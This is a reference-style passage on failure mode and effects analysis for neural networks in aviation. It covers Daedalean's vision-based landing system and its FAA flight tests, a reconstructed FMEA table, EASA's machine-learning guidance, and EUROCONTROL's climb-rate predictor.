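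- **The full system integration**, which covers the mechanisms around the network that support the safety case. A reader cannot judge whether they would catch the errors that matter most.
- **The fault tree analysis**. A reader cannot see how much of the permitted probability the network receives, or whether the tree counts the pilot's lookout as an independent safeguard.
- **The assignment of development assurance levels**. Cima and colleagues call for a "high (relative)" level for the network and the software around it, but a reader cannot learn which level they chose or why.

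The report's chapter on the safety of the traffic detector has headings for the hazard assessment, the fault tree and the assurance levels, but none for an FMEA. In the usual civil process, the FMEA would supply the events at the bottom of the fault tree. Here the network's failure cases from step 5 would have to supply those events, but the public version does not include the tree. Cima and colleagues also placed the methods for verifying each failure condition outside the project's scope. An outside reader can therefore check whether the severity classes are reasonable and whether the statistical argument is valid in general, but not whether Daedalean's traffic detector would meet any of the limits those classes impose.

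## The landing system flown for the FAA, with a worked FMEA table

Several analyses that EASA and Daedalean withheld for the traffic detector are public for Daedalean's landing system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) lists the system's functions, rates its failure conditions, assigns assurance levels and draws two fault trees. It also describes test flights with FAA staff on board. It has no FMEA, but an analyst could fill in much of one from its material.

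Daedalean wrote the report and the FAA sponsored it. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, and the FAA released the results in May 2022, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022). The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Daedalean wanted to offer pilots of small aircraft a backup for when satellite navigation fails.

### How the system computes its guidance

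This is the landing system that EASA and Daedalean used as their example in 2020. It gives guidance in daylight from two nautical miles before the runway down to 0.3, in these steps:

1. A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second.
2. The runway detector finds runways in the full image and follows them from one image to the next. It consists of a neural network and conventional tracking software, much like the traffic detector.
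3. The pilot or the flight plan selects a runway. Software crops the image around it and shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels.
4. A second neural network, the runway extractor, computes six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in the crop, such as the point where its two sides would meet if extended.
5. The pose converter, which is conventional software, turns these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway (its pose).
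6. A Kalman filter smooths the poses, and the system displays how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

The pose converter also needs the runway's width, because in a single image a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one farther away. It takes the width from an onboard database.

The runway extractor consists of four networks with the same design, which Daedalean trained from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the runway's geometry and its own uncertainty. The system averages the four geometry estimates and adds the spread among them to the estimated uncertainty. Separate monitoring functions check the sensors and the image quality.

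Daedalean chose the six numbers partly to avoid a cause of failure. The four corners of the runway would have been a simpler choice, but trees or bad weather can hide a corner, and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in the computed height.

### The flights of March 2021

Daedalean tested a prototype on 31 March 2021 at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast, in a Cessna 182 flown by a pilot from Avidyne. The aircraft made eighteen approaches over two flights. The training data included some of the runways, but not two parallel runways at Vero Beach. The prototype differed from the planned product in two relevant ways. Out-of-distribution detection was off because Daedalean had not finished it, and the onboard computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds.

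The first flight took place around midday in clear weather. On two approaches the pilot turned sharply to stress the system, and it lost the runway for a few seconds. The software estimates how the runway moves in the image between detections, and this estimate was not accurate enough over 1.4 seconds of hard turning. On two of the four approaches to a Vero Beach runway, several runways were in view and the system never tracked the right one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway.

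The second flight began before sunset and ended in near darkness. On the first approach, the guidance put the aircraft slightly too close to the runway and slightly too low because the database had the wrong runway width. As the light faded, the distance at which the system detected the runway fell from about 1.4 nautical miles to just over one. The FAA's pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. It did not engage on the final landing, but by then the light was well outside its operating limits.

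The report's appendix records a more serious failure that the main text omits. On two approaches during the second flight, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the later version, which has out-of-distribution detection, easily recognises such cases and gives no guidance. The main text and the appendix number the approaches differently, so readers cannot match every failure to a particular landing.

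Daedalean said in its press release that the system had performed well. That reasonably describes most of the approaches, but eighteen approaches are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even eighteen flawless approaches would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of such approaches. The flights are more useful for identifying failure modes.

### Five categories of failure

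Balduzzi and colleagues sort the system's failures into five categories:

- False positive: the system tracks something that is not a runway. Matching against the database should limit this to objects near a real runway, although the river was between airports.
- False negative: the system completely misses the target runway while it is in view and within the operating limits.
- Track interruption: the system finds the runway and then loses it for a while. It extrapolates the aircraft's position for a short period, then stops the guidance.
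- Late acquisition: the system starts tracking the runway too long after it comes into view.
- Incorrect guidance: the system tracks the selected runway but reports a wrong pose. Either the error is larger than the requirements allow, or the stated uncertainty is too small to account for it.

Most of these would fit the checklist in the 1980 military standard. For example, a track interruption is intermittent operation, and a false negative is a failure to operate when required. The exception is misstated uncertainty, because a relay does not output an estimate of its own uncertainty. In this system, the filter uses the stated uncertainty to weight readings, and the monitor uses it to determine whether to show any guidance. An error in the stated uncertainty can therefore do harm even when the pose is only slightly wrong.

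For each category, the system's requirements set a target for a measure such as false positives per flight hour or the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds. The public report lists these measures but not their target values.

### Severity and assurance levels

The hazard assessment rates three of the four functions that EASA lists for this system: detecting a runway, providing guidance and monitoring. It covers both advisory and autonomous use, as the traffic detector's assessment does, but autonomous use was outside the project's scope and serves only as an example.

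| Function | Failure condition | Advisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a runway | Function lost, with or without a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Detect a runway | False positive | Minor | |
| Detect a runway | False negative | Minor | |
| Provide guidance | Function lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Provide guidance | Function lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Provide guidance | Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
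| Provide guidance | Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitor the system | Function lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitor the system | False alerts | Minor | Minor |

The advisory ratings are mild because the pilot can see the runway and land without help. Undetected wrong guidance is rated Major because it may look correct at first, and the crew must notice the error and correct the approach. With no pilot, the same failure could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore state that autonomous use requires an independent monitor that compares the guidance with data from other sensors.

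The development assurance levels follow from the worst rating in each group. Detection is level D for both advisory and autonomous use, while guidance and monitoring are level C for advisory use and level A for autonomous use. The monitor needs the same level as the guidance because a wrong output would go unnoticed without the monitor.

The Major ratings also affect how Daedalean could get the system approved. One goal of the project was to prepare for approval as safety equipment that no regulation requires. The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) has one section for equipment with minor failure conditions and another for equipment with more severe ones. By Daedalean's assessment, the landing system belongs in the second group.

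### The two fault trees

A full safety assessment would include a fault tree for every serious failure condition. Balduzzi and colleagues published two, both for advisory use, and chose conditions that had occurred during the flights.

The first tree starts with a loss of guidance that the system does not report. This happens only if the guidance stops and the function that should indicate the loss also fails. The guidance can stop because the light sensor fails, the software fails to pre-process the image, or the system fails to track the runway. Under the tracking failure, the tree shows the detector losing the runway and the network missing it in several consecutive images.

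The second tree starts with wrong guidance that the system does not report, and it too requires the indicating function to fail. The guidance can be wrong because the network does not find the runway in enough consecutive images to establish a track, so the software extrapolates the aircraft's position instead of measuring it. Alternatively, the system may have a track but derive wrong quantities from it. In the tree, this happens when the system has locked onto the wrong runway or onto an object that is not a runway, the crew has selected the wrong runway, or the database contains the wrong dimensions.

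Neither tree includes probabilities. The monitor that should have indicated these failures did not yet exist during the flights, so one of the two conditions in each combination was always met. Any lost or wrong guidance would therefore have gone unreported.

The second tree also has no separate event for the runway extractor misjudging the geometry when the system has locked onto the correct runway and the database has the correct width, even though most of the report's statistics are about this error. Misstated uncertainty has no separate event either. A bottom-up analysis of the extractor's outputs would probably catch both.

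The tree also gives reason to question level D for runway detection. If the detector mistakes something else for a runway, the guidance can be wrong, which is Major with a pilot and Catastrophic without one. Civil practice can allow a lower level for a function when an independent one guards against its failures, but the report does not justify level D this way. Its hazard table for autonomous use has no entry for false positives.

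### A reconstructed FMEA table

The following table is this reference's own arrangement of the report's failure categories, hazard ratings and flight experience as an FMEA of the two functions that contain neural networks. Daedalean and the FAA did not publish it. A blank cell means the report does not support an entry. Severities are given first for advisory use, then for autonomous use, and assume that the system gives no warning.

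| No. | Function | Failure mode | Possible causes in data or inputs | Local effect | Effect on the aircraft | Detection | Severity | Metric for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a runway | False positive | Too little training data on similar objects, such as a river with bridges | Software tracks an object that is not a runway | Crew rejects it and lands visually | Crew checks the image; out-of-distribution detection | Minor / blank | False positives per flight hour |
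| 2 | Detect a runway | False negative | Several runways in view; low light | No track and no guidance | Crew tries again or lands visually | Crew sees the runway | Minor / Minor | Probability of missing a visible runway for more than t seconds |
| 3 | Detect a runway | Track interruption | Sharp turns; consecutive missed images | Software extrapolates, then guidance stops | Crew lands visually; autopilot stops the approach | Crew notices the loss | Minor / Hazardous | Share of time the system keeps its track |
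| 4 | Detect a runway | Late acquisition | Fading light | Guidance starts late | | | | Probability of a delay longer than t seconds |
| 5 | Provide guidance | Pose error above the limit | Runways unlike those in the training data; crop without a runway | Filter receives a wrong pose | Aircraft leaves the correct path and may hit the ground if no pilot corrects it | Crew compares guidance with the view; uncertainty limit | Major / Catastrophic | Probability that guidance stays on while the error exceeds the limit |
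| 6 | Provide guidance | Stated uncertainty too small | Runways absent from the training data | Filter gives a wrong pose too much weight | Same as row 5 | | Major / Catastrophic | Share of errors within the stated uncertainty |

Row 4 has the most blanks because late acquisition, though one of the five categories, does not appear in the hazard assessment. Its severity presumably depends on how late the guidance arrives. The detection cell in row 6 is blank because the failure is in the stated uncertainty, which is the system's main protection against bad guidance.

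The causes come mostly from the flights and from the team's study of the largest errors, so the list is certainly incomplete. Balduzzi and colleagues also looked for causes in the images by blurring one small square at a time and measuring how much the computed pose changed. The extractor relied mainly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. On an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, however, the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer. An analyst could enter a change in the surroundings as a possible cause and test it with altered images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines the internal workings of a runway network because engineers cannot trace learned behaviour back to a specification.

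### How much of the image space the data covered

The last column of the table names metrics but does not give their values, which an FMECA would need. The report's safety chapter contains a good deal of evidence, but it does not provide a usable probability for any of the six rows. Rows 5 and 6 have the most support because the runway extractor was the project's main subject. Rows 1 to 4 depend on the runway detector, and the report does not give its error rates.

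Daedalean had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. To check how well the images covered the operating conditions, the team divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 cells. About 70% of the cells contained at least one image. Most of the empty cells were positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as a steep approach far to one side.

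This test is lenient because one image is enough to fill a cell and the test doesn't account for which way the aircraft is pointing. If the team had divided the three orientation angles in the same way, there would have been a million cells, and the real images could have filled at most about a fifth of them. Weather and surroundings would add further dimensions. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the data are not complete enough, and identify poor weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 metres as gaps. They deserve credit for publishing this, because *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a new set of runway images, reports that work on vision-based landing rarely describes its operational design domain in detail.

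Coverage helps fill in the causes column of the FMEA. A gap in coverage, such as desert surroundings, is an untested condition in which the network might fail. But the coverage ratio cannot be converted into a failure probability, because a network might work perfectly in the empty cells or fail in some of the full ones.

### The size of the errors

For row 5, an analyst needs the probability that the pose error exceeds a limit. The team first divided each of the extractor's errors in the six geometric quantities by the uncertainty the network had predicted for it. If the uncertainty estimates are correct, these normalised errors should follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The errors roughly fit this distribution but deviated from it at the extremes.

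The team then calculated how far the average normalised error in service could be from the measured one. For errors with a normal distribution, the margin is

ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of test images, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails to hold, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. With a cautious σ of 5, a million images and a δ of about one in 100 million, the margin is 0.03.

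The team had not collected any test images because the system was still in design. It used the validation images instead and assumed, for the sake of the example, that a million test images would give the same results. It estimated that collecting and labelling a million images would take 46 hours of flying and about six weeks of work by 20 people. The validation sets held around 12,000 images in total. With that number, the formula gives a margin of about 0.26, almost as large as the biggest average error the team measured (0.28). Even this margin is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the images are independent.

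The team also removed one runway from the calculation, because the network's errors there had a clear bias that would have distorted the next stage of the analysis. Removing it may be acceptable when illustrating a method, but it would be a mistake in an FMEA, because row 5 covers runways on which the network is consistently wrong.

Even a million images covering every runway would only guarantee the average and spread of the errors, while row 5 concerns rare large errors. The measured normalised errors departed from a normal distribution at the extremes, so an analyst can't rely on that distribution to estimate how often large errors occur. If it held exactly, about one error in 16,000 would be more than four times the stated uncertainty.

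### Errors on unfamiliar runways

Performance was much worse on runways that were not in the training data. The following figures are for a model after 275 rounds of training, so a later version may have done better. The vanishing point is where the sides of the runway would meet in the image if extended.

| Measure | New images of familiar runways | Unfamiliar runways |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, height of vanishing point | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels |
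| 95th percentile of the same error | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels |
| Median error, distance to the near end of the runway | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels |
| Errors within the stated uncertainty, height of vanishing point | 73% | 23% |
| Errors within the stated uncertainty, distance to the near end | 76% | 27% |

The typical error was about ten times as large on unfamiliar runways. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the runways it was trained on, and that it needs images of more runways, a simpler design or more variation in training.

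The last two lines of the table are relevant to row 6. About 68% of errors should fall within the stated uncertainty, which is one standard deviation, but only about a quarter did on unfamiliar runways. For the height of the vanishing point, we would expect that result if the real errors were typically more than three times as large as the stated uncertainty. The system therefore appears overconfident on unfamiliar runways, where caution matters most, although the uncertainty estimates from the four networks together tended to be too large over the validation images as a whole.

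So there is good evidence for the failure mode in row 6 and its cause, but estimating its probability would also require knowing how often pilots will land on runways that the network handles badly. That frequency depends on where Daedalean sells the system and which runways it adds to the training data.

### Detecting bad inputs and bad answers

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch crops that do not contain a runway. The team tested it on false detections collected in flight. At the chosen setting, its recall was 96.4% and its precision was 98.6%. Judging by how these figures change with the setting, recall here appears to mean the share of runway crops that the check accepted, and precision the share of accepted crops that contained a runway.

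These results are good, but they do not include the share of false detections that get through, which is the figure needed for row 1. Precision depends on the mix of real and false crops in the test. If false crops were rare, the check could let many of them through and still reach a precision of 98.6%. The test also covered only one kind of unusual input. The real crops that the check rejected showed runways very far away, very close or hard to see, so a stricter setting would reduce wrong guidance but cause more interruptions and late acquisitions.

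Failures in rows 5 and 6 are harder to detect because the crop does contain a runway and only the answer is wrong. Romeo Valentin, who co-wrote the FAA report, later worked on this problem at Stanford University. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) borrows a check from satellite navigation, because a network's stated uncertainty is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than needed to solve for the six unknowns in the aircraft's pose. The software finds the pose that best fits the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and rejects the answer if the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainty.

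The check fails if the wrong corners happen to fit a different pose, because then there is no mismatch. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large an error could remain undetected. Their protection level is the smallest distance or angle ℓ for which

Σ P(fault) · P(error > ℓ and no alarm, given the fault) ≤ permitted risk − unmonitored risk

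The sum runs over the kinds of fault the analyst has listed, and the unmonitored risk covers rare combinations the system does not check. If ℓ exceeds the largest error that is safe for the landing, the system declares itself unavailable. The formula has much the same structure as the criticality number in an FMECA, and it also needs a probability for each kind of fault, which is missing here too. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level would be infinite without assumptions about which faults can occur.

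### Errors that last for several images

Cima and colleagues had warned that a neural network's errors might persist from one image to the next. For the landing system, the team measured this. It calculated the integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly how long one has to wait before an error tells us nothing about the next:

τ = 1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between errors one image apart, ρ₂ the correlation two images apart, and so on. If errors are independent, every ρ is zero and τ is one image. The extractor's errors had correlation times between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, or 16 to 21 images, averaged over the approaches in the training set. On one approach to Buochs, the correlation time for one of the quantities reached six seconds. A 90-second approach contains 540 images, but for estimating an error rate they provide only as much information as about 30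 independent images.

The later calculations in the report nevertheless assume independent errors. To test the Kalman filter, the team simulated two approaches with a fresh random error for every image, and the filter removed the large outliers. The simulation probably overstates the filter's performance, because a filter can average out errors that change from image to image much more easily than an error that lasts three seconds.

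The assumption matters even more for row 3. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 10% of images and the software drops a track after ten misses in a row. If misses are independent, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ that the system loses the runway during five minutes of tracking. If the detector still misses 10% of images but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the correlation time is 2.8 seconds, similar to the one measured for the extractor. Five minutes would then contain about 18 runs of misses, and about seven of them would last ten images or more, long enough for the software to drop the track.

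This is only an illustration, since the team measured the correlation of the extractor's errors but did not publish the same figure for the detector. But it shows that the published formula cannot give the probability for row 3 until someone measures how the detector's misses cluster. Rows 2 and 4 have the same problem. The report calculates an average delay of just under a second before the system starts tracking a runway, assuming that the detector misses 5% of images independently and needs five detections in a row. In fading light, the misses would cluster and the delay could be much longer.

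The formula for row 1 has a different weakness, because it leaves out the only kind of false positive that the flights produced. It gives the very small chance that random false detections line up and look like a moving runway. The false positives during the flights were real objects that the network misidentified as runways, and it would repeat the error in image after image. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better training data to remove such errors.

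### Why a network FMEA would miss the database fault

None of the six rows covers the wrong runway width, although it caused one of the failures in flight. The table analyses the functions that contain neural networks, and both networks worked correctly. The detector found the runway and the extractor measured its shape in the image, but the pose converter then applied the right formula to the wrong width.

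The computed distance is proportional to the runway width in the database. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every distance comes out about 6% too short. When the aircraft is one nautical mile away and 300 feet up, the system reports 0.94 nautical miles and 281 feet. The approach angle is still correct because it depends on the ratio of height to distance, and both are wrong by the same factor. This matches the Florida results, where the distance and height were off but the approach angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite measurement.

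The protections around the network would not catch this fault. The image is ordinary, so out-of-distribution detection accepts it. The error has the same sign in every image, so the filter cannot average it away. The extractor's uncertainty is correctly low, because it describes the geometry in the image. The outline the system draws over the runway looks correct. Testing on a million more images would not reveal the fault either, because the network's score does not depend on the database.

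An analyst could find this fault by extending the worksheet to the pose converter and asking what happens if each of its inputs is wrong. The row would list a wrong width as the cause and a wrong distance and height as the effect. Its probability would come from the quality control of the database, which does not involve machine learning. Daedalean's analysis identifies the fault through the fault tree, which works back from the effect to the cause.

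An entry in that row's detection column would require an independent measurement of position. The design in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), for example, compares the camera's result with satellite and instrument landing system readings. Daedalean's engineers used satellite positions to evaluate the Florida flights, but Daedalean intends its system as a backup for when satellite navigation has failed, at runways that may have no instrument landing system. The crew would then have the altimeter and the view from the window, and in the example above they would have to notice a 19-foot difference.

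## What regulators now ask for

EASA used the lessons of its projects with Daedalean to write guidance for other applicants. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue came out in 2024, covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act while a person supervises them (Level 2). EASA asks applicants to identify how a machine-learning component can fail and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, to estimate how likely each failure is. The paper is not law, and EASA warns that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, which records an issue that the applicant has to resolve before approval.

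EASA wants a system with machine learning to carry no more risk than an equivalent conventional one, and it wants applicants to show this while changing the existing safety assessment as little as possible. Under the guidance for large aeroplanes, engineers should err on the safe side when failure rates are imprecise, and EASA asks for the same caution with neural networks.

### Where EASA names FMEA

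One of the concept paper's two versions of the assessment is for aircraft and providers of air traffic services. Their engineers follow the usual civil process. If the system contains machine learning, they also choose performance metrics, plan for unsuitable inputs, list the sources of uncertainty and identify the failure modes of the machine-learning item. EASA does not name FMEA in this list, but it refers aircraft applicants to the SAE guides ARP4754B and ARP4761, whose usual process includes an FMEA.

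The other version is for organisations that support air traffic services without providing them, for instance by supplying surveillance data or traffic forecasts. EU rules require these organisations to perform a "safety support assessment", and EASA lists a "failure mode effect analysis" of the machine-learning item as a step in that assessment. The supplier has to show that its system will behave as specified, and only as specified.

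EASA gives no reason for the different wording, but FMEA suits the supplier's position. The supplier of a traffic forecast can trace a fault as far as a wrong forecast, but may not know what a controller in another country will do with it. The effects columns of the supplier's worksheet therefore end at the wrong forecast, and the air traffic service provider has to judge the severity.

### Objective SA-01 and its nine means of compliance

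Both versions fall under one objective, SA-01, which calls for the applicant to perform the assessment and address whatever is specific to machine learning. EASA lists nine "anticipated means of compliance", or ways of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. The last column of this table relates them to the FMEA worksheet, a comparison EASA does not make.

| No. | What the applicant does | Related part of an FMEA or FMECA |
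|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assigns an assurance level to the component | None |
| 2 | Chooses metrics for the component's performance | Failure rate |
| 3 | Plans for inputs outside the operating conditions | Causes, detection, compensating provisions |
| 4 | Lists and classifies the sources of uncertainty | Causes |
| 5 | Reduces random uncertainty and assesses its effects | Effects, failure rate |
| 6 | Lists the failure modes and the means of detecting them | Failure modes, detection |
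| 7 | Derives a cautious probability for each failure mode from the metrics | Failure rate and mode ratio |
| 8 | Allows for worse performance on new data | Failure rate |
| 9 | Verifies that the system meets the safety requirements, including independence | Compensating provisions |

The sixth item, only two lines long, is the closest to a conventional FMEA. The applicant has to "establish a taxonomy" of failures, then evaluate the possible failure modes and how to detect them. EASA provides no minimum checklist like the one in the 1980 military standard, so two applicants with the same network could list different failure modes and both comply.

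### From a metric to a probability

In a footnote, EASA departs from the convention that software has no failure probability. It says that the chosen metrics should yield "empirical probabilities of each failure mode relevant for the safety assessment".

This demand rules out some common metrics. An analyst cannot tell from an average position error of two metres how often the error exceeds ten metres. If an error above ten metres is the failure mode, the applicant has to count the outputs that exceed that limit. A single accuracy score is also unsuitable because it combines missed runways with false detections, which have different effects.

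EASA suggests nine steps for getting from the metrics to safety requirements:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the failure modes.
3. Choose metrics, with provisional thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Calculate how much worse the network could perform on new data, and set a margin for this.
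6. Recalculate the probabilities with the margin.
7. Analyse how the software after the network changes these probabilities.
8. Study the cases with large errors and develop remedies.
9. Write the safety requirements.

Reducing the margin in step 5 can require a great deal of test data. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 1% chance that the bound fails, a margin of one error per 100,000 images requires about 23 billion independent test images. A different bound needs only about 460,000, but the network must get every one right. EASA expects that some margins will be too large to use. The applicant can then constrain the training to get a stronger bound, or change the design of the system. Step 7 may also help, since tracking software can remove many of the network's errors if they do not persist from one image to the next.

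Step 8 comes closest to filling in the causes column of the FMEA. If the large errors cluster in images taken when the sun is low, the applicant can add a safeguard or prohibit use of the system at those times.

Applicants have to supply a probability, but EASA acknowledges in another footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. It also points out that the error estimates are averages and says applicants should take this into account, but doesn't explain how.

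### Unsuitable inputs and missing knowledge

EASA distinguishes the operational design domain of the machine-learning component from the operational domain of the system around it. For example, a landing aid's network may need full daylight, while pilots may also use the system at dusk. At dusk, the component has to keep providing guidance in some other way, perhaps with a conventional routine. At night, which is outside the system's own domain, the component cannot provide guidance. The system then has to detect this and alert the crew, who need a procedure for continuing safely. To check whether images fall within these limits, EASA suggests techniques such as the out-of-distribution detector from its first project with Daedalean.

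Means 4 and 5 concern uncertainty, which EASA divides into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data contain no snow, and suitable new data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it remains however much data the developers collect. The applicant has to minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and allow for the rest in any quantitative assessment. For epistemic uncertainty, EASA relies on learning assurance, its term for planned and documented work on the data, training and testing.

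This division is awkward for an FMECA because conditions that nobody included in the data, which are among the most worrying causes of failure, count as epistemic. They add nothing to the calculated probability apart from the margin for new data. EASA deals with them much as aviation has long dealt with software errors, by requiring careful development.

### No items at level A or B

Under the first means of compliance, EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at development assurance level A or B, or at the corresponding levels for ground systems. EASA explains that there is little operating experience with the guidance, and that some objectives still have no means of compliance for the most critical uses. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

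Under this limit, Daedalean's landing system could qualify as a pilot display (level C) but not as a source of autopilot commands (level A). The traffic detector would have difficulty qualifying even as a display, because some of its failures are Hazardous, a classification that normally requires level B.

EASA also does not allow applicants to reduce the assurance level for items inside the component. An applicant therefore cannot develop two networks in a level C component at level D by arguing that each compensates for the other's errors. Separate machine-learning components in one system may have different levels. EASA's wording does not make clear whether an independent conventional monitor outside the component could lower the level of the component as a whole.

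EASA is cautious about redundancy in general. Under means 9, an applicant who duplicates a function should check that the expected benefit is real, for example by testing whether the two items' errors are uncorrelated. The applicant may use architectural changes to make up for incomplete evidence about the learning process or how the network reaches its answers. This partly supports engineers who favour runtime monitors, but such changes cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, so an applicant who adds a monitor still has to list the network's failure modes.

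### Updating the analysis in service

EASA wants applicants to build up service experience with neural networks like that which analysts already have with relays. Under objective SA-02, applicants decide which data to record in operation, and under SA-03 they set target values and thresholds for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests updating the original safety assessment with these data throughout the product's life.

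This works better when someone can find out afterwards that the network was wrong. For example, if a network predicts how fast an airliner will climb, radar shows the true rate within minutes, so every prediction can be checked. But if a camera system misses a small aircraft that transmits no signal, and the pilot doesn't see it either, the recording may contain no sign of the failure. The FMEA row for missed aircraft would then understate the failure rate.

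### An FMEA of a trajectory predictor

The climb predictor is a real case from the concept paper's annex. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that manages traffic flow across Europe, predicts each flight's path in three dimensions and time. It recalculates the path when, for example, an airline changes the flight plan or the aircraft deviates from its course. A normal day has 30,000 flights, and the updates and simulations produce roughly 300 million trajectories. EUROCONTROL wanted a neural network to estimate climb and descent rates, which a program called Curtain would use to calculate the path.

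Because EUROCONTROL does not provide air traffic services in this role, its engineers performed a safety support assessment. They first identified the parts of the system the change would affect. They then used FMEA to find failures that could cause the service's output to be lost, incorrect or late, and linked each failure to a degraded mode of the service. They also held structured brainstorming sessions to look for anything that could contribute to these modes. The system had not yet been shown to meet the resulting requirements.

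EASA prints the main outcomes without the FMEA table and refers readers to EUROCONTROL's full report. Arranged by worksheet column, the published material looks like this:

| Column | Published content |
|---|---|
| Item | Neural network that estimates climb and descent rates |
| Failure modes | Incorrect prediction; late prediction |
| Causes | Design faults in the network; exhausted memory, disk space or processor capacity |
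| Effects | Six numbered degraded modes, three affecting the service's availability and three its integrity |
| Detection | Curtain checks predictions against set criteria; an alarm reports slow predictions |
| Compensating provision | Curtain calculates the rate another way, for instance from a table of aircraft performance |
| Severity | None, although the software has to meet SWAL 4, the lowest of four assurance levels |
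| Probability | None |

The detection and compensation entries are better than those for most camera systems because the older method of calculation still exists and a program can easily reject a climb rate that no airliner could achieve. A rate that is 20% too high is harder to reject. EUROCONTROL had not settled the validity threshold, since one of its requirements is to run tests that refine it.

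The blank in the probability row matters because so many trajectories are predicted. If one in a million were wrong, there would be 300 wrong trajectories a day. Most might be harmless on their own, since each prediction passes through people and other systems before any decision is made. A run of similar errors could be more serious because it might give a false picture of how crowded an area will be.

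EUROCONTROL assumes that "by design, consecutive incorrect rate prediction for different flights cannot occur", on the grounds that developers would discover such errors during testing and improve the network. This describes a test plan and doesn't identify any design feature that prevents the errors. The network's inputs include wind forecasts and aircraft type, so a bad forecast or a new aircraft type could affect many flights in the same way. An FMEA should list both as causes.

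The network also shares memory, disk space and a processor with Curtain and other critical processes, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that exhausting these resources would affect all of them. It still lists the alternative calculation as a mitigation for the degraded modes in which this could happen. This fallback is weaker than it assumes, because it is not independent of the network when shared resources run out. EUROCONTROL's other defences are load tests and monitoring of the computer's resources.

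The data preparation suggests another cause. The engineers removed flights with several climbs and descents because these made the model worse. Unless the finished system recognises such flights and handles them differently, the network will have to make predictions for a kind of flight it was not trained on. The engineers also removed samples with climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute, about 0.1% of the 400 million, as physically unrealistic. The 1,000 figure is probably a misprint, because airliners often climb faster than this and the limit would have removed far more data.

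EUROCONTROL used the first issue of the concept paper, from 2021, so the case does not show whether applicants can provide the probabilities that the 2024 issue requires.

### A trial on a helicopter system

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), an aerospace thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, starts from the 2024 issue. Dalla Corte worked with Leonardo's helicopter division on a Runway Alignment System, whose machine-learning component, the Trajectory Change Predictor, outputs numerical values.

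Dalla Corte proposes the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error exceeds a set threshold. Suppose one model is always wrong by one degree, while another is exact 99 times out of 100 and wrong by 100 degrees the other time. Both have an average error of one degree. With a threshold of five degrees, the first has an exceedance rate of zero and the second a rate of 1%. The exceedance rate is the kind of metric EASA calls for in its footnote, because it directly gives the empirical probability of one failure mode.

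Dalla Corte combines a global performance requirement with a local one and an operational tolerance. His case study has tables for hazards, assurance levels, quantitative requirements and uncertainties, but none for an FMEA. He leaves a probability of failure per flight hour to future work, so the exceedance rate cannot yet go into a fault tree whose other entries are rates per hour.

### EASA's proposed rules

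EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that these general specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal, still to come as of September 2026, will apply them to individual fields of aviation, including aircraft design. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not responded to them, so the proposal was not in force.

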